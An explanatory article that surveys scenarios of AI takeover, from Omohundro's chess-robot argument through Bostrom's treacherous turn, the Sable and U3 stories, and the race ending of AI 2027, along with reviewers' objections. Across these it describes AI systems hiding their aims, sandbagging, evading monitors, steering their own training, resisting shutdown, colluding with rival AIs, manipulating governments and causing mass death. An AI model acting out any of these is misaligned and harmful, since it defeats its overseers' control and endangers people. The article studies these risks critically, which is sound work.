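# How a superhuman AI might outmaneuver humanity, and what could become of people afterwards

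## What does it mean for an AI to exploit human strategic weaknesses?

An AI takeover is an event or process after which AI systems hold effectively all power and people cannot take it back. It has not happened, and researchers disagree about whether it could. Many of them have still described ways it might happen, and in a good number of these the AI starts by earning people's trust or worsening their quarrels rather than by using weapons. People then hand over things they would have kept if they had understood the situation.

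Most of these scenarios involve a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking, including planning and persuasion. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose label for AI that can match or surpass people across a broad range of intellectual tasks, though newspapers often treat the two as the same. An AI is misaligned when its objectives differ from what its developers intended. An objective here is whatever result the system's choices reliably work towards, and the word implies nothing about feelings. If developers want contented users but train an AI to maximise the hours that people spend in an app, that AI is already misaligned, and how much harm it does depends on how capable it is.

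A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world against all opposition. The holder may not use it that way. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This was a similar kind of lead, though probably not a large enough one, and the United States did not try to use it to conquer the world.

The word "doom", common in press coverage, is more ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Two narrower words distinguish these outcomes. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction is the death of every human, as distinct from mass death with survivors. A takeover disempowers humanity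 by definition, but does not necessarily cause extinction.

### Why a harmless task can set an AI against people

In most takeover scenarios, the AI comes into conflict with people because of its instrumental goals, not because it hates them. Instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, help with almost any final objective. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this in a 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), with a robot that only plays chess.

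Suppose the robot's objective is to play as many good games as possible, it plays ten a day, and its owners plan to switch it off tonight. If it lets them, it will play no more games. If it resists, with a one-in-a-hundred chance of running for another year, its expected total is 0.01 × 3,650, or 36.5 games. Resisting therefore serves its objective better, even if it has no fear of death. A second computer would let it play twice as many games, so by the same reasoning it should try to get one.

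If everything else stays the same but the owners will keep a well-behaved robot running for another month and scrap a disobedient one immediately, obedience is now worth 300 games and resistance still only 36.5. The robot therefore obeys until its odds improve, and until then its owners see a docile machine.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued that a system whose goal is to play chess should also copy itself if copies mean more chess, and should resist any change to its goal because it would then play less. He recalled audience members standing up to shout at him, and critics who called the idea anthropomorphic or thought it held only for evolved creatures. He replied that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and bacteria. He allowed for odd exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off. He did not think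 the problem was hopeless, because he had seen no evidence that giving machines safe goals is extremely hard, only that simple fixes tend to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

The argument about instrumental goals requires a system that plans in the wider world and keeps an objective from one day to the next. An ordinary chess program only searches over moves on a board, so it cannot plan to stop anyone from switching it off.

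Tests of whether current chatbots behave this way are easy to overinterpret. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), a sceptical essay, re-examines an experiment that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had summed up as "They want to survive like we do." The experimenters had told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and supplied a company email that announced its shutdown and explained how it might copy itself to a new server. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot does without such prompting. It does fit Omohundro's claim in a narrow way, because the chatbot's goal was to promote renewable energy, and copying itself was a means to that.

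### The weaknesses

A strategic weakness is a lasting feature of human decision-making that an opponent can exploit. In the precise sense that Omohundro borrowed from economics, an agent is open to exploitation if it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His example was someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If a ticket seller charges her a dollar for each move to a city she prefers, she will agree to three trips and end up where she started, three dollars poorer. Omohundro wrote that "adversaries have an incentive to find your irrationalities". He expected a self-improving AI to look for such faults in its own design and remove them by rewriting itself, which people cannot do.

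Better reasoning would not fix most of the weaknesses in takeover scenarios, though, because they are not errors of logic. Suppose five fishing crews share a lake, and all of them know that the stock will collapse unless they catch less. A crew that cuts back alone leaves more fish for the other four, so nobody cuts back. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes the AI industry in similar terms, with each company and each country under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. An AI can exploit such divisions by offering each rival an advantage over the others, or by making each more afraid of the others, so it does not have to beat them all together. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026), an Associated Press explainer, lists manipulating governments into conflict among the routes to catastrophe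 that experts have envisioned.

Inside a single organisation, this rivalry creates pressure to deploy first. In the same way, a newspaper editor whose story needs another day of checking might print it tonight after hearing that a competitor has it too. Axios reported that leading AI companies face pressure from shareholders and investors to build fast, and that planned stock-market listings could add to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" in his own industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him about the race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This pressure benefits a misaligned AI by shortening the tests that might have caught it.

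An AI could also exploit trust earned by good service. If a bookkeeper keeps perfect accounts for fifteen years, the owner of the firm might reasonably stop countersigning the cheques, since a long clean record is evidence of honesty. But a patient thief would deliberately build the same record, and so would the chess robot that obeys until its odds improve.

People often depend on advice they cannot check. Few drivers can tell whether a mechanic is right that their brakes need replacing, and the usual remedy is to ask a second mechanic. This works less well with a superintelligent adviser, because only another AI could follow its reasoning, and that AI might be a copy of the first or share its objectives. Even when people could check advice, they often do not, because their attention is limited. A tenant signs a forty-page lease after reading four pages. Similarly, an AI that writes code,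 reports and requests faster than any staff can review them leaves its overseers constantly approving work they have not fully read.

An AI could exploit emotional attachment even when the victim has all the facts. A widower might keep sending money to an online sweetheart after his daughter has shown him that the photographs are of someone else. An AI's devoted users would likewise be ready to defend it, and some might do so despite the evidence against it.

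The last weakness on the list is that some people give in to bribes or threats. A customs officer might wave a container through because a smuggler has paid him or knows about his affair. An AI would need money or secrets to do this. In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, says that an escaped system might find ways to get at money such as Bitcoin. If only one employee in a thousand would take a bribe, an AI that approaches a thousand of them separately has about a 63% chance of finding at least one who accepts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). But it will also have made hundreds of offers to people who refused, and any of them could report it.

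### Exploitation and force

An AI could overpower people, or it could trick or persuade them into helping it. The difference is whether its plan would fail if the people involved chose differently. For example, a plan to talk a laboratory into making a pathogen fails if the laboratory refuses, whereas a pathogen already loose in a city spreads whatever its victims decide.

Scenarios usually combine force and deception. In one of the oldest, an AI tricks nuclear powers into firing on each other, so the AI supplies only the deception and humans supply all the force. Barbara Ortutay and Kelvin Chan reported in an Associated Press article, *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (Claims Journal, 2026), that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, had ruled this out for now because nuclear command systems have strict safeguards. The researchers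 added that this could change if militaries build AI into nuclear decision-making.

The distinction matters for two reasons. First, an AI starts out with no army or factories, but it can exploit people through a text channel alone. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar point about human tyrants, who were seldom the strongest men physically and rose by convincing others. Second, only comparable force can stop force, but people can fix at least some of their weaknesses in advance, for example by signing agreements with rivals or continuing to require a second signature on cheques.

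### How the idea developed

The worry predates the term "artificial intelligence". In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) reproduces the passage in a timeline of early arguments. Turing said little about how this would happen, but Irving John Good, a British colleague from his wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine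 would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers often drop.

Good's argument explains how a machine might get far ahead of people, but not why it would then act against them. Omohundro offered an answer to that second question with his chess robot. In a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists imagined machines capable of "out-manipulating human leaders", the ability most relevant to this subject. The same year Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described the danger at length in his book *Superintelligence*. In 2003 he had introduced the best-known example, an AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories because somebody asked it for paper clips. The book added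 a sequence of phases by which such a system might take over, including a long one in which it hides its intentions.

These arguments became news in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. In September Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up its own development, much as Good had described, and that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at 10%.

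Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told Ortutay and Chan of the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and help the companies recruit. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Ortutay that the cleverest models need enormous data centres to run, so an escaped one would have almost nowhere to go. This is a strong objection to the idea of an AI hiding on ordinary computers, but a weaker one to the scenario Aguirre described to Ortutay, in which the AI rents space from a cloud provider and pays its bills.

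## How would an AI seize power in secret?

Many takeover stories follow a single AI that hides its objectives until it is too strong to stop. Nick Bostrom set out the standard version in 2014. Two longer versions appeared in 2025, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and one by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. These stories are fictional, so they are not evidence that a takeover will happen, but they help readers work out what an AI would need to be able to do and when people could have stopped it.

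### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's story begins with a "seed AI", a system meant to improve its own design. In the phase he called pre-criticality, its programmers still do most of this work, but the AI takes over more of it as it gets better. Its usefulness and the rivalry between laboratories are enough to keep the project going, so the AI doesn't need to deceive anyone. The programmers could easily stop at this point, since they still understand most of the system and can switch it off.

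The next stage is recursive self-improvement. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, the AI becomes the main force behind its own progress and causes the intelligence explosion that Good had predicted. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that by the end of this stage, "the system is strongly superintelligent". The team's limited attention is a weakness here, because the AI changes its own design faster than they can check. They could pause it to catch up, but they might lose their lead.

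During covert preparation, the AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and, if it has to, escapes from its developers' control. It exploits the trust it has earned, and may deceive or rob people outside the laboratory. Bostrom thought it might persuade whole countries to adopt a policy, or use hacking to get money or military robots. This phase is people's last chance to discover the plan and stop the AI.

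The AI would need to be very capable to succeed in this phase. Bostrom listed six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could hack better than any individual expert would not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own AI tools, could still keep it out.

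In the final phase, overt implementation, the AI carries out its plan in the open. It no longer needs to exploit human weaknesses to get people's cooperation, and nobody can stop it. Bostrom suggested that it might begin by killing everyone with a weapon it had prepared in secret. Or it might ignore people, who would then die as its factories and power plants covered the land they lived on.

### The treacherous turn

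Bostrom called the switch from good behaviour to open conflict the treacherous turn. The *Treacherous Turn* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, explains why an AI might wait. A weak AI gets more from trading with people than it could take by force. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it also has to seem friendly while people can still shut it down or change its goals. Neither reason applies once the AI is strong enough.

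This undermines the usual way of checking whether a machine is safe, which is to test it. Bostrom imagined years in which each smarter generation of driverless cars and other machines causes fewer accidents than the last, until everyone concludes that smarter machines are safer. A developer then tests a seed AI in a sandbox, a sealed environment where it can do no damage, and approves it after it behaves perfectly. The safety record was real, but it came from machines too simple to plan around a test. Once a machine is smart enough to do that, Bostrom argued, making it smarter makes it more dangerous.

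A clean test record is stronger evidence that an AI is trustworthy if a deceptive AI would slip up often. Suppose a tester initially thinks an AI is equally likely to be trustworthy or deceptive, and it then passes a thousand tests. If a deceptive AI would never slip up, she learns nothing and should still put the chance of deception at 50%. If it would fail one test in a thousand at random, it would have a 37% chance of passing them all (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and she should lower her estimate to about 27% (0.37 ÷ 1.37). If it would fail one in a hundred, the perfect score should almost completely reassure her. Tests therefore work best on AIs that are still bad at hiding deception, and a developer who catches one has a warning about its successors.

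A treacherous turn can happen without a lie. Bostrom also described an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, the best way to do this is to be helpful. Later it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its goal never changed and it may have hidden nothing, so a search for deceptive intentions might not have found any.

### Sable

Three chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describe a treacherous turn by Sable, an AI made by a fictional near-future company called Galvanic. As SuperSummary's study guide to the book retells the plot, Galvanic gives Sable hard mathematical problems and lets it think for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI systems. One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproven when the book appeared and that AI helped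 to prove in November 2026.

In one scenario, an AI called Sable reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and it thinks better when it runs on more chips. If each list counts as one word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as much as Sable does in one night, according to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the notes to a video retelling.

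Within an hour, Sable's thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring systems no longer detect thoughts about escape. Sable concludes that it could accomplish more without its constraints. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* that training gave Sable tendencies to pursue knowledge and never waste a scarce resource, and that these grew into preferences nobody intended. At this stage Sable needs only to think in a form its monitors cannot read. Galvanic is vulnerable because it trusts safeguards that worked on earlier models. The company could have stopped Sable here by halting the run when the monitors could no longer interpret its thoughts.

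Sable solves several modest problems but hides that it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, because the proof would attract too much attention. It also predicts how the next round of training will change it, and shapes its work so that the training will strengthen its own aims. The engineers conclude from the good results that nothing is wrong. They could have refused to train on reasoning that nobody understood, but they go ahead, and within days Galvanic is selling Sable to corporate customers.

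The copies on the customers' networks work together to steal Sable's weights, the file of numbers that determines how it behaves. They then run a copy that nobody monitors on 2,000 GPUs obtained through theft, fraud or blackmail. This plan requires hacking skill and a way to coordinate unnoticed, and it takes advantage of how hastily Galvanic and its customers put Sable to work. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that better security at Galvanic might have prevented the theft. The stolen copy has only 1% as many chips as Sable had during the test. Sable thinks better with more chips, so it is probably easiest to defeat just after it escapes.

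Sable now has the same problem as its makers. It wants to become smarter, but further training might change its goals, and it does not understand itself well enough to rewrite itself by hand. So it breaks back into Galvanic and replaces the company's next public model, Sable-mini, with a version of its own design. Over two months the new copies befriend lonely people, run scams and take remote jobs behind computer-generated faces, while a human intermediary sets up robots in a remote barn. Sable has to persuade a vast number of people at once, and it exploits their loneliness, their greed and the difficulty of knowing who is really on a video call. This plan also creates thousands of potential witnesses. Galvanic could have caught the switch by comparing the model it released with the one it had approved.

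Three months later, other AIs are a bigger threat to Sable than people are. Sable spoils rival companies' training runs, starts scandals and turns researchers against their employers. The companies might have exposed the pattern by sharing what they had seen, but they distrust one another and are unlikely to do so. Sable still cannot wait indefinitely, because some military laboratories keep their computers off the internet, where it cannot reach them.

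Sable still needs people to keep its data centres running, so it does not try to kill everyone. It uses a specialised copy of itself to design a virus that causes a mild cold and, about a month later, several kinds of cancer. The virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco, and the police arrest a researcher there. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. Because Sable-mini can propose a cure for each patient, people devote every GPU in the world to running it, and robots take over the jobs of the dead. People now depend on an AI whose advice they cannot check, and the emergency leaves them no time to try. Stricter laboratory security might have stopped the outbreak. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, that governments could require laboratories that make DNA to check for dangerous sequences.

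Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without losing its goals. It becomes superintelligent, builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, and no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would probably kill the remaining people deliberately. If it did not, they would die anyway when its power plants boiled the oceans or its solar panels blocked out the sun. This last step relies entirely on force, and people in the story have no way to resist it.

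### What reviewers made of the story

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander (2025) liked much of the book but not this part. He called Sable's ability to get much smarter by running on more chips a deus ex machina, and knew of nothing like it at the time. He thought it turned a story about many AIs improving over years into one about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a technique likely, they should have defended it, because it is their main disagreement with more moderate researchers. He also found the hacking and bioweapons needlessly dramatic. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he had worked on, companies instead give a misaligned AI control of the economy because it makes business sense.

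AI in Context's video showed that the plot works without the invention. Its version of Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, much like a scaled-up version of today's models. This answers part of Alexander's objection, but it gives no reason to expect one AI to get so far ahead of the others.

Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible* (2025), makes the related criticism that the story relies on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from below human ability to far above it, which the book mentions in two sentences and never defends. If progress is more gradual, people will meet weaker versions of Sable first and can learn from their failures. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier draft that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, and Collier disagreed.

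Yudkowsky has a point about the final strike, which only requires AIs to become strong enough eventually. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, he and Soares sketch a version without a breakthrough, in which people patch one problem after another until one day the AIs could succeed if they tried. But Collier's objection is stronger against the long period of hiding before the strike, because an AI that improves slowly spends more time able to scheme but not yet able to conceal it.

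Kraus argued that each obstacle Sable gets past is also a place to build a better defence. For example, cheap language models could continuously read a more powerful AI's memories, emails and other output for signs of malice. He also found it implausible that nobody in the story suspects an AI. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers, and the plague lasts for years without anyone asking whether an AI caused it. He thought the world would be more alert by the time a machine could prove the Riemann hypothesis.

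Events have supported him on this point. Months before AI helped prove the hypothesis, OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so an investigator today would be unlikely to rule out an AI. But suspicion might not be enough, because a government that suspected Sable during the plague would still have to decide whether to switch off the only source of cures.

Other reviewers focused more on the argument the plot was meant to support. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the book's argument urgent but "not well developed". Transformer's *Book Review* praised the book's explanation of why nobody can predict how a superintelligence would attack, but complained that the book made too many assumptions without enough justification.

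Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They point out that every added detail makes a story less likely, even if each detail is plausible. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely to be right, has only an 11% chance of being entirely right. They would have preferred to tell ten stories or a hundred, all with the same ending. They think the ending is the predictable part, just as someone playing the chess program Stockfish can expect to lose without knowing which moves it will make.

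They also say they made things harder for Sable than they needed to. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that they gave the company good precautions so that readers would not blame the disaster on recklessness, and that they expect the worst real companies to be less careful. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes Sable's spread as an especially slow version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped almost straight to the end.

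This reply is reasonable, but if the story's details are only illustrations, plausible ones don't support the book, just as implausible ones don't refute it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

### Clymer's two years

In Sable's story, people help the AI without knowing it, and a plague makes them depend on it more. Joshua Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, imagined an AI called U3 that turns countries against each other and then attacks what is left. The story starts in early 2025 and takes about two years. Its main steps all have a possible point of failure:

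| What happens | Human weakness | What U3 must be able to do | Where people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U3 takes over research at the company that made it, and staff cannot follow its reasoning | Commercial and national rivalry, which leads people to ignore the warnings | Do AI research faster than the staff | Managers could pause until someone understands the system |
| U3 develops objectives of its own and keeps up a cooperative front | Trust earned by good work | Work out what its overseers want to see | A test could catch it in a slip |
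| Now superintelligent, U3 controls the company's computers, sabotages safety measures and spreads copies to rival countries | Dependence on systems that people no longer check for themselves | Hack and hide on a large scale | Staff could keep safety checks on machines that U3 cannot reach |
| U3 uses false intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers | Fear between rival states | Invent evidence that convinces governments | Leaders could check the evidence through a separate channel |
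| U3 releases engineered diseases, and societies collapse | None, since this is force | Make and spread biological weapons | Early detection could save some people |
| From hidden industrial bases, U3 outgrows the remaining governments | The willingness of some people to collaborate | Build up industry while the rest of the world is in ruins | A collaborator could reveal the bases |

The few human survivors live in places that U3 manages and have no say over what happens to the Earth. Clymer's scenario ends in disempowerment after mass death, but not in extinction. Whether an AI would have any reason to keep survivors is a separate question.

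The war depends more on human weakness than any other part of this story. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, MIRI expects an AI to avoid visible action until it is confident of winning, except perhaps to cause chaos or distract the people who could stop it. A war would do both, because each side's army would be busy fighting the other. Humans have also gone to war on false intelligence before. The United States made its case for invading Iraq in 2003 partly on the word of an informant who later admitted that he had lied about mobile weapons laboratories. However, American officials already wanted to act against Iraq, and some intelligence officers doubted the informant before the invasion. Starting a war between two major powers with strong reasons to avoid one would probably be harder.

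By December 2026, most of Clymer's two years had passed. AI was speeding up AI research, as Amodei had written in September, and companies were still racing. But there was no sign of a war or plague started by an AI, and the warnings had not stayed inside the companies. More than a thousand of their employees had signed a public statement about the race. Clymer meant his timeline as a possibility, so a missed date does not refute the rest of the story.

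### A hidden aim, patience and a late move

Bostrom's AI, Sable and U3 all hide an objective and wait to make a decisive move until people can no longer respond. A hidden objective is hard to keep because it has to survive every round of training, which is why Sable puts so much effort into influencing how it is trained. Every copy also has to keep the secret. A human conspiracy of thousands would probably leak, because some members would want a reward or have second thoughts. Copies of one AI might be more loyal because they share an objective. But they would probably share faults too, so a test that exposes one copy may expose them all.

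IAI's essay *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI that does not age can plan over longer periods than most people would consider. This assumes the AI stays in operation. If it has a 15% chance each year of being found out, retrained or replaced, its chance of lasting ten years is about 20% (0.85¹⁰), and developers currently replace their best models within months. An AI in that position might have to give up or act early with poor odds, and a failed attempt would clearly warn everyone else.

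These stories are frightening because the AI moves late, and people may see little sign of it beforehand. Ze Shen Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares this to the 1973 coup in Chile. In March, President Salvador Allende's coalition increased its share of the vote to 44%. In September, the armed forces overthrew him and began a dictatorship that lasted 17 years. But the generals already had an army when they started plotting. A misaligned AI would have to acquire its means of force while pretending not to want any, and each theft or recruit could expose it.

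Chin concludes that the safeguards against a sudden takeover belong mainly at the start, for example halting development when models come close to dangerous levels of automated research. In the stories, too, the AI was easier to stop early. Galvanic could have stopped Sable by cancelling one night's run and losing some mathematics. Two years later, during the plague, switching it off would have meant giving up the cures that were keeping people alive.

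## How could people hand over power willingly?

Sable and U3 had to steal computers and hide from their makers. In other scenarios, people give AI systems computers, and later factories and weapons, because each step looks sensible at the time. Some of these scenarios include an AI with a hidden objective, but people lose control even in those that don't.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The most detailed version came from a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, that stays a few months behind it. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, depending on a single vote.

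By then OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any person and guards the company's network. The safety team has noticed that Agent-4 seems to think about deception while doing unrelated work, and they suspect it is working against them. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee to oversee the company jointly with its managers. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4 until they know more.

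In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 has lied about some of its research, but the committee has heard the case against it. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, adds in its summary that the people voting stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. After the vote, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away.

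Agent-4's next job is to design its successor, Agent-5. It has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human researchers trying to keep its models safe. The researchers want Agent-5 to follow the company's written rules, but Agent-4 builds it to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 does most of this work openly, because making an AI loyal to Agent-4 requires much the same research as making one loyal to OpenBrain. When people ask about the suspicious parts, Agent-4 pretends they are too complicated to explain.

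In November, Agent-5 sets out to win more freedom from the committee. It builds a tool that appears to read an AI's thoughts. The tool gives the right answer in every case people can check, then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee is easy to convince because it had already decided that things were probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since. China's leader, now frightened of both America and the AIs, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them.

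AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes cabinet members and generals talking to an AI called Agent-5 for hours every day by the end of 2027. Those who refuse fall behind rivals who use it. Agent-5 slants its advice slightly and arranges favours between politicians. It might blackmail a stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. It could already attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it stays useful. The economy is booming and nothing looks like a defeat, but the scenario describes this as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control.

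In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, after a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. According to a footnote, the safety case is true but does not address what Agent-5 might do on its own initiative. Many people lose their jobs, but governments advised by Agent-5 compensate them so well that they do not mind.

DeepCent's AI works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. Their objectives differ, but they agree to support each other against people. Agent-5 then persuades American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about America in Beijing. As each country responds, the warning given to the other becomes more accurate. Both governments waive regulations in special zones for robot factories, which produce a million robots a month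 by the end of the year.

America and China then sign a peace treaty in 2029, agreeing to replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which they believe will help both countries flourish. But the old AIs help design it, and it serves them instead. Diseases are cured, poverty ends, and people trust Consensus-1 more with each week that it doesn't betray them.

By early 2030 the robots have filled their zones, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build on land where people live. It is now self-sufficient, able to run, repair and expand its own chips, power and factories without human labour. It builds around people for about three months, then finds them too much of an obstacle. It releases a dozen engineered diseases that spread silently through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors in bunkers.

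### How much of the story depends on lies

Agent-4 and its successors get much of what they need from people without deceiving them. People reject a pause because they are ahead, rely on Agent-5 because it gives good advice, and build the factories because investors get rich. The AI Futures Project remarks that the AI easily obtained wider deployment because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". The AIs still have to deceive people about whom Agent-5 serves, what the thought-reading tool shows and what the treaty really does, and they have to prepare the final attack in secret.

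Agent-5 is still exploiting people when it uses rivalry between states to argue for its own deployment and earns trust in order to betray it. But an AI in this position has an easier task than Sable, which had to recruit thousands of strangers without any of them finding out. Agent-5 needs less skill at persuasion because the people it has to persuade already want to deploy it.

The lies it does need are fragile, as the other ending shows. In that ending, two committee members vote the other way, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that let Agent-4's copies coordinate. Researchers then isolate frozen versions of the model from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past work. Their answers contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. This ending is happier, but it leaves a small committee of executives and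 officials with power over everyone else.

The sham treaty is probably the hardest part of the race ending to believe. Two rival governments have to accept a replacement that their own AIs proposed, and miss a flaw that benefits both AIs equally. But the story is not absurd, because each government's inspectors would have good reason to look for tricks by the other country and might be much worse at looking for a trick by both AIs at once.

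### The changing dates

In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. The scenario is easy to misread as a prediction that all this will start in 2027. The most likely year can come before the median when the possible dates stretch far into the future. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next ten years 8%, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that AGI has arrived does not pass 50% until 2031.

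Their forecasts then moved both later and earlier. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the story, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI reaches that level when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecast dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

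The biggest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 after all, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had until then given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the story.

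All of these dates are about when AI research becomes automated. They make the first half of *AI 2027* look more plausible than it did a year ago, but they are not evidence about the second half, in which officials ignore a specific warning and generals put machines in charge of weapons. A faster schedule could make those decisions more likely by leaving less time to think, or less likely by frightening people into stopping.

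### Getting what you measure

Six years before *AI 2027* was published, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a loss of control with no master plan. His *What failure looks like* (2019) argued that the usual picture of a malicious AI taking its makers by surprise was probably wrong. It described a slow failure and a sudden one, which he expected to overlap.

The slow story starts from the fact that trial and error works only on things people can measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 600 of them, and the city rewards an AI for reducing the number of reports. The AI could prevent 100 burglaries, which would cut reports by about 60. Or it could make the reporting form so tedious that half of those 600 victims give up, which would cut reports by 300. An AI that tries both and keeps whatever cuts reports the most will choose the tedious form, even though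 it prevents no burglaries.

Christiano expected the same thing to happen across society. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would grow rich on paper and try to use their money to change the world, while their AI advisers convinced them they were succeeding. Laws would appear to solve problems whether or not they did. For a while, people could notice each failure and choose a better measure. Eventually these corrections would also become too complicated for them, so they would hand the work to systems that are themselves trained to maximize a score.

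People might never all agree that something has gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a time, and experts could reasonably argue that the AIs' effective goals were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

In this slow scenario, AI systems exploit people only on a small scale. They take advantage of individuals' gullibility because doing so raises a number they are rewarded for, as some advertising does now, but none of them is trying to rule. Humanity loses control because people habitually reward what is easy to count, which is a broader weakness than gullibility and does harm even if no opponent exploits it.

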